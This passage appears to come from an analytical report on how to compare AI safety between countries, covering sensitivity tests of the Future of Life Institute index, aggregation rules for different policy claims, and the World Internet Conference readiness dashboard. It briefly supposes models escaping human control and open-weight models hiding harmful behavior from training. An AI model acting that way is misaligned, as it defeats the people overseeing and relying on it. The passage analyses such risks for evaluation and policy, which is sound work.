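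Removing an indicator measures a different kind of influence from holding it constant, as Paruolo and colleagues do. An indicator that nearly duplicates the others is closely correlated with the final score, so holding it constant would greatly reduce the score's variance. But removing it would change few ranks, because the others carry the same information. Holding an unusual indicator like low-carbon energy constant can reduce the variance only slightly, even though removing it changes many ranks. An evaluator should say which kind of influence a figure describes.

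Indicators with equal weights can also have unequal influence within this index. The indicator for fairness and non-discrimination correlates at 0.93 with the score for its dimension, compared with 0.70 for environmental impact. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that each indicator could account for on its own, which is 86% for fairness and non-discrimination and 49% for environmental impact. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that they could have rebalanced the weights, but kept them equal for simplicity.

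### Twenty-eight comparisons of American and Chinese firms

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index allow a small test of the same kind. Combining the index's seven scores, one overall and one for each domain, with four simple ways to summarize a country's firms gives 28 versions of the comparison between the five American and three Chinese companies. Each cell below shows the American score minus the Chinese one, with letter grades converted to numbers on the institute's scale.

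| Score | Mean | Median | Best firm | Worst firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| Current Harms | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.00 | -0.70 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.47 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.37 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| Information Sharing | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 0.30 |

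The United States leads in 25 of the 28 cells, two are ties, and China leads in one. All three exceptions are in the worst-firm column. China's lead is in Current Harms, where xAI got an F and the lowest-scoring Chinese company, DeepSeek, got a D-.

The values for the domain letters are probably the lowest in their ranges, since all nine companies in the index have an overall score above the average of their letters. Rechecking the cells with the full range for each letter leaves 24 certain American leads and one certain Chinese lead. Either country could lead in the other three. One is the mean for Current Harms, and the other two are the apparent ties, since two companies with an F may have different scores.

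The table is also small enough to calculate sensitivity indices by hand. The average American lead ranges from 0.21 points under the worst-firm rule to 1.85 under the best-firm rule, and from 0.18 points in Current Harms to 1.77 in Risk Assessment. The next table gives the indices for the size of the lead and for its direction, counting a cell as 1 if the United States leads and 0 if it does not.

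| Choice | Size, first-order | Size, total | Direction, first-order | Direction, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rule | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Score used | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The choice of firm rule affects the size of the lead more than the choice of domain does, and the two act almost independently. But interactions between them account for nearly half the variance in which country leads, because the United States loses its lead only when the worst-firm rule is combined with one of three domains.

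### Leaving out each firm as well

All 28 cells use the same eight firms. Recomputing the table with each firm left out in turn adds a third choice, which firms to include, and brings the number of versions to 252.

| Firm left out | US leads | Ties | China leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 25 | 2 | 1 |
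| xAI | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| All versions | 217 | 19 | 16 |

The United States leads in 86% of the versions. Of China's 16 leads, 15 are in Current Harms. The other is in the overall score when DeepSeek is excluded and each country's lowest-scoring firms are compared, because Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is then higher than xAI's 0.65.

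Some of the reversals are too small to trust. Without OpenAI, for example, the American mean in Current Harms is 1.35 and the Chinese mean is 1.37, but letter grades are too coarse to establish a difference of 0.02. A reversal in the medians holds whatever the exact scores were. Without Anthropic, the American median in Current Harms falls from a C to between 1.35 and 1.65, which is below the Chinese median of at least 1.7.

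The 86% is the share of versions in which the United States leads, not the probability that American firms are safer. Many versions are nearly the same calculation, because the overall score is an average of the six domains and dropping one firm leaves the other seven. The figure also depends on which options the analysis includes. The United States leads in 182 of 189 versions (96%) if the worst-firm rule is left out, but in 35 of 63 (56%) if it is the only rule used.

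### Why another set of tests can still reverse the result

All 252 versions rely on the same evidence and the same panel of reviewers, so recombining the grades cannot reveal a flaw in the evidence that affects every Chinese company. For example, if unpublished testing made all the Chinese grades in Risk Assessment too low, every version for that domain would contain the same error and still show an American lead.

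Changing the set of tests can also change what is being measured. On the education benchmark *ELBench*, the Chinese group leads the American one by 12 points out of 100, mainly because its models refuse more requests. On the institute's overall scores, converted to a 100-point scale, the American group leads by 4 to 41 points, depending on the firm rule. An evaluator who varied only the firm rule would therefore find the American group ahead every time, but adding *ELBench* as another option would produce a Chinese lead in some results.

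This does not make the institute's result wrong, because *ELBench* tests how models answer, while the institute mostly grades how companies manage risk. According to the OECD's handbook, a robustness check is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible composite score. The handbook puts a sound theoretical framework first, meaning a clear account of what the score should measure and why the chosen indicators measure it.

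That framework also determines which alternatives belong in the analysis. To test a claim that one country's models resist jailbreaks better, the evaluator should vary the jailbreak benchmarks, attack methods and scorers. Adding a test of social bias would change the claim being tested. For the broad claim that one country's AI is safer, almost any safety test is a legitimate option, so the results will vary more and the ranking is more likely to reverse.

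Evaluators can make a ranking look fragile by including options that nobody would defend, or make it look solid by leaving out options that would change it. Publishing the list of options before calculating any results makes both harder. For rankings that already exist, evaluators can report every version they computed and explain separately why they trust some more than others.

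## Which rule fits which policy claim

People compare the safety of different countries' AI for purposes such as deciding what to buy, warning the public, defending a law or tracking a rival. Each purpose involves different models and a different kind of harm, so no single way of combining results suits them all. The table gives five common claims and a suitable rule for each.

| Claim | What to compare | How to combine it | Main objection |
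|---|---|---|---|
| "Our agencies should not buy their models" | The exact products on offer | No average; each product passes or fails | Tests can't show what a government might later force a developer to do |
| "People here are exposed to less harm" | All models that people in the country use | Harm rates weighted by local use | Some victims never used the model that harmed them |
| "Their models raise the risk of catastrophe" | The most dangerous model available | The maximum, with and without that country's models | Some catastrophic risks add up across models |
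| "Their regulation makes firms safer" | Firms under different rules | Equal weight per firm, adjusted for capability, size and openness | Regulation may itself change capability and openness |
| "They are catching up on safety" | The same firms and tests at two dates | Change in the gap on a fixed scale | Fixed tests go out of date |

### Buying a model

A government agency needs results for the specific product it buys, tested the way its staff will use it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critical analysis of OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, mentions a typical case, the Australian Public Service's increasing use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI models. Testing those models through OpenAI's own service would not show the effect of anything Microsoft had added or removed.

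An average can also lead an agency to the wrong purchase. Suppose an agency requires a score of at least 80 on a data-protection test. Country A's three products score 95, 85 and 60, and country B's score 84, 82 and 50. Country A has the higher average, 80 against 72. If the agency bought only from country A for that reason, it could get a product that fails, and it would turn down two from country B that pass.

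The best argument for banning a whole country's products is that its government can compel a developer to cooperate, however well the product tests. This was the argument behind the American ban on Kaspersky. For AI, the government could make the developer change the version that follows the one the agency tried. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model that the agency runs from its own fixed copy. The developer can't alter that copy, although it could still contain harmful behavior hidden during training.

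### Harm to people in one country

A claim about exposure concerns the people in a country, wherever the models come from:

Harm per person = (uses per person) × Σ_m u(m) × h(m)

Here u(m) is model m's share of use in the country, and h(m) is the fraction of its uses that cause harm. The sum is the usage-weighted harm rate. The formula does not include the developer's country, so a South Korean who uses ChatGPT counts toward South Korea's figure.

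A country where each use of AI is safer can still have more harm per person if its people use AI more often. If people in country A use AI 10 times a week and one use in 1,000 causes harm, there are 10 harms a week per 1,000 people. If people in country B use it 20 times a week and 0.8 uses in 1,000 cause harm, there are 16 harms a week per 1,000 people.

Nobody has good figures for h(m). Evaluators can substitute failure rates from tests, but a model can fail a test without injuring anyone. Official incident counts can miss real injuries, since a country with no reporting system will appear to have few incidents.

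Usage weights also miss people who are harmed by someone else's AI. The World Internet Conference says the most pressing risks now are misuse and crime, false information, and failures of critical systems. A person in Norway can lose money to a scammer who wrote the messages with a model in another country, and Norwegian usage figures would not include that model. Counting victims where they live, for example through crime surveys, works better for such harms.

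### Catastrophe and the weakest link

An average is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse because an attacker blocked by one model could look for another (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

A public good is something that everyone can enjoy and that one person's use does not reduce, such as a stable climate. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest that the safe development of advanced AI may be one. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules, in which the amount depends on the smallest or the largest contribution. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security and illustrated them with city walls.

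| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = Σ x(i) | One wall, whose strength depends on the builders' combined work |
| Weakest link | X = min x(i) | One wall of uneven height, which attackers cross at the lowest point |
| Best shot | X = max x(i) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

x(i) is member i's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets. If attackers can use any country's models and will pick the most helpful one, AI safeguards work like the wall of uneven height.

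The weakest-link rule also affects how much effort each developer has reason to make. In Varian's model, a system's chance of working depends on the effort of two agents, who both benefit if it works but would each rather do less. Under the weakest-link rule, neither agent benefits from making more effort than the other, so the one with less to gain determines how much effort both make.

Suppose P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), effort costs 1 per unit, and the agents gain 10 and 2 if the system works. If each could protect the system alone, the first would choose a 90% chance of success and the second 50%. Under the weakest-link rule, they reach at most 50%. If they chose their effort jointly to maximize their total benefit minus effort costs, they would reach 83%.

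Hirshleifer's own conclusion was more optimistic. Communities provide too little of most public goods, but he found this problem much milder under the weakest-link rule, because a member who shirks lowers their own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for the theory, including its prediction that people free-ride least under this rule.

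The optimism depends on the members having similar costs and benefits. In Varian's model, identical agents can reach the best level of effort voluntarily. AI developers differ widely in how much they invest in safety, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Developers are therefore probably closer to the example with gains of 10 and 2. Varian's remedy is to require a level of care and hold anyone who falls below it liable. For AI, that would mean minimum safeguards for every developer of dangerous capabilities.

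The number of developers matters too. If each has an independent 95% chance of keeping adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty. So a country with more developers of highly capable models could add more to the danger, even if its average developer were as careful as any other country's.

The weakest-link rule should pick out the most dangerous model, taking capability into account, because a model with no safeguards is not a threat if it is too weak to help an attacker. The rule does not fit research on defenses as well. That research is closer to a best-shot case, where the best result matters most, because other companies can copy one company's discovery.

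Judging a country by its riskiest model works even less well for accidents. If ten models could each escape human control independently, the risks would add up. With one model at 2% and nine at 1%, the chance of at least one escape is 10.5%. Making the worst model as safe as the others lowers that only to 9.6%. For loss of control, a country's total risk across models can therefore matter more than its maximum.

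Under this rule, the risk of deliberate misuse depends on the most dangerous model an attacker can get from any country. Suppose the most dangerous model has a danger score of 60 in country A and 55 in country B, and an attacker can get either. Removing B's models leaves the maximum at 60, while removing A's lowers it to 55, so only A's models raise the risk.

If both countries had a top score of 60, removing either country's models would leave the overall maximum unchanged, so each could say that its own made no difference. OpenAI's 2025 framework asks for an assessment of competitive dynamics, and a critical analysis of the framework argues that this could make the company more willing to deploy dangerous capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues warn that shared responsibility for AI safety must not make leading developers and states less accountable. An evaluator should therefore report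 each country's own maximum as well as the change from removing its models. Because a single faulty result could decide either figure, the evaluator should also retest the few highest-scoring models.

### Whether regulation makes firms safer

Regulation acts on firms, so a comparison used to judge its effect should give each firm equal weight. Weighting by use could turn the result into a description of one large company. The comparison also has to adjust for capability, size and openness, since a rich company with a closed model may have strong safeguards under any law.

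The Future of Life Institute's index has five American and three Chinese firms, too few to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of capability, size and openness. An ordinary regression would have to estimate those four effects and a baseline from only eight scores. Adding firms would make the estimates more precise, but the main problem would remain. With only two countries, the estimated effect of regulation could reflect any other difference between them.

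Comparing the same firms before and after a law takes effect is more convincing. South Korea's AI Basic Act entered into force in January 2026. Suppose Korean firms' average score rose from 50 to 62 over the following year, while similar firms elsewhere rose from 55 to 63. The law's estimated effect would be 12 − 8 = 4 points, assuming that Korean firms would otherwise have improved as much as the others. The comparison firms may also be regulated, because the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe.

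Adjusting for openness and capability can hide part of what a law does. If a law leads a company to keep a dangerous model closed, that choice is one of the law's effects, and adjusting for openness removes it from the estimate. Evaluators can reduce this problem by adjusting instead for each firm's size, capability and openness from before the law.

Narrower claims need less evidence. Chinese companies label AI-generated text to meet a national standard. This is reasonable evidence that regulation affects labeling, but it doesn't show that Chinese regulation makes models harder to misuse.

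### Catching up

A claim about progress requires the same tests, firms and scale at both dates. Otherwise a change in the list of firms can look like an improvement. Suppose a country has two firms, scoring 30 and 50, and its rival averages 70. If a third firm joins with a score of 85, the country's average rises from 40 to 55 and the gap halves, although neither original firm has improved. The higher average reflects a real change in the country's industry, but it is not evidence that the existing firms are catching up.

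Even with the same tests and firms, whether the gap is narrowing can depend on how one measures it. If the leader's failure rate falls from 2% to 1% and the follower's from 20% to 12%, the difference shrinks from 18 percentage points to 11, but the follower goes from failing 10 times as often as the leader to 12 times as often.

Fixed tests become less informative because developers may train on the questions, models may reach the top of the scale, and new kinds of attack appear. Evaluators can deal with this by running the old and new tests side by side for one round. If the gap between two countries narrows from 20 to 15 points on the old test and then from 24 to 18 on the new one, it shrinks by a quarter each time. The final gap is about 56% of the original, provided both tests measure the same kind of safety.

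### One score or a set of results

A single composite score is easy to report and remember. It also gives the company in last place a clear reason to improve, whereas a company with mixed results can point to its best one. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues see similar advantages in national wellbeing indices, which can track progress, compare countries and help identify weak areas.

The alternative to a composite score is a dashboard, which shows each result separately. In 2026 a United Nations expert group on measuring progress beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators and left composite scores for later work. Bad results stay visible on a dashboard even when other results are good, and firms have less reason to focus on the easiest points.

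Suppose a firm scores 80 on disclosure and 40 on jailbreak resistance. Ten more points would cost $1 million for disclosure and $20 million for jailbreak resistance. With equal weights, either improvement raises the arithmetic mean by 5 points, so the firm will publish more documents and leave its safeguards alone. Under the geometric mean, the disclosure improvement adds 3.4 points and the jailbreak improvement adds 6.7, but disclosure still costs less per point gained. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues also find that limiting how far a high score can offset a low one reduces the incentive to choose the cheaper improvement without removing it.

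Dashboards, however, let politicians and companies quote whichever result suits them. da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend publishing a dashboard along with a composite score that summarizes it. If rankings barely change under other reasonable methods, they suggest using the simplest transparent one. If rankings change a lot, they suggest reporting ranges or groups and explaining the values behind the chosen method. They also advise giving a country that fails a minimum requirement the lowest score instead of excluding it, so that it can't avoid comparison by failing.

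For AI safety, a composite score makes more sense for a firm than for a country. A firm's managers can change its safeguards, testing and disclosure, so a bad grade puts pressure on the people who can fix the problem. A government has much less control over a national score that mixes several firms' models with its own laws. It could at least improve a composite that covered only its laws and regulators.

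### Twenty-four countries without a ranking

The World Internet Conference published a dashboard of this kind, covering China and the United States, in November 2026. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening of the conference's annual summit in Wuzhen, China, on November 3, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). The project's leaders included a Cambridge researcher, but the writing group came from the conference and Chinese research institutions, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax. Outside checks are useful because of these affiliations, and the criteria are detailed enough to allow them.

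The assessors started from 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute. They grouped these into 22 secondary indicators and gave each country a tier on each, from S (the highest) to D. The tier depends on which combination of facts they found, not on a points total. In the charts, S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements." About two thirds of the countries reached that level for setting standards, but only about a fifth did for controlling the deployment of risky systems.

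The rules weight enforcement heavily, which sometimes gives odd results. For AI law, a country can reach tier A with a bill before its legislature and one regulatory meeting about a specific product. A country with binding AI laws in force but no such meeting, investigation or penalty gets a B. Evidence of enforcement is valuable, but few people would call the first country's arrangements more stable.

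The conference says that its sample should not be read as "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity." The organizers therefore don't have to decide how to weight incident reporting against research funding. They also avoid ranking their host country, which many readers would have distrusted whatever the result.

The drawback is that a government with weak results faces less pressure, and readers who want to know whether the United States or China is better prepared get no direct answer. Some will make their own ranking by counting tiers, and the result will depend on how they count. Suppose one country has 11 S tiers and 11 D tiers, and another has 22 B tiers. The first leads 11 to 0 if readers count tiers at A or above, but the second leads 22 to 11 if they count tiers at B or above.

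The conference could have published a partial ranking without choosing any weights. One country would rank above another only if its tier were at least as high on every indicator and higher on at least one. Few pairs of countries would meet that test on all 22 indicators, but more would meet it within a single area of governance, which has only three or four. Readers could then see which countries are clearly behind and which comparisons depend on priorities among the indicators.

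### What a national claim should disclose

Anyone who says that one country or group of countries is safer should disclose what they are comparing, which firms and tests they included, the scale, the weights, the date, the missing data, and the range of results under other reasonable choices. For a claim about governments, they should list the countries instead of the firms.

The conference ranks no countries, but it makes one claim that can be checked this way, which is that "High-income countries have higher overall readiness" for frontier AI risks.

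| Item | What the conference discloses |
|---|---|
| Object | Documented preparation for AI risks outside the military, not how models behave |
| Countries | 13 high-income, 8 upper-middle-income and 3 poorer countries, chosen partly for their available information |
| Tests | 130 facts in 22 indicators, with the conditions for each tier |
| Scale | Five tiers, with the share of results in each; no formula for "overall readiness" |
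| Weights | Equal for countries and indicators within each area of governance; none stated across areas |
| Date | Laws and institutions as of August 31, 2026; enforcement and other actions from January 2024 |
| Missing data | Counted as "No" |
| Range under other choices | None |

This is more than most national claims disclose, but the treatment of missing data could favor the conclusion. If richer governments publish more documents or have better websites, assessors will find more evidence for them even where the arrangements are similar. Recording "not found" separately from "no" would show how much this matters. A country with four of ten facts confirmed and three unknown would then score between 40% and 70%.

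Some evidence also counts more than once. Joint international safety testing can help a country on three different indicators, and the assessors credit EU law separately to France, Germany and Italy, three of the 13 high-income countries. The poorest group has only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so in areas with three indicators, a single result changes the group's figures by 11 percentage points. The conference could test the claim by counting the shared EU rules once, using B instead of A as the cutoff, and leaving out one country at a time.

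These problems may not reverse the conclusion, since the conference describes the other two groups as substantially below the high-income one. But the evidence supports the narrower claim that, in public documents available by August 31, 2026, assessors found more developed arrangements for governing frontier AI in 13 high-income countries than in 11 others.
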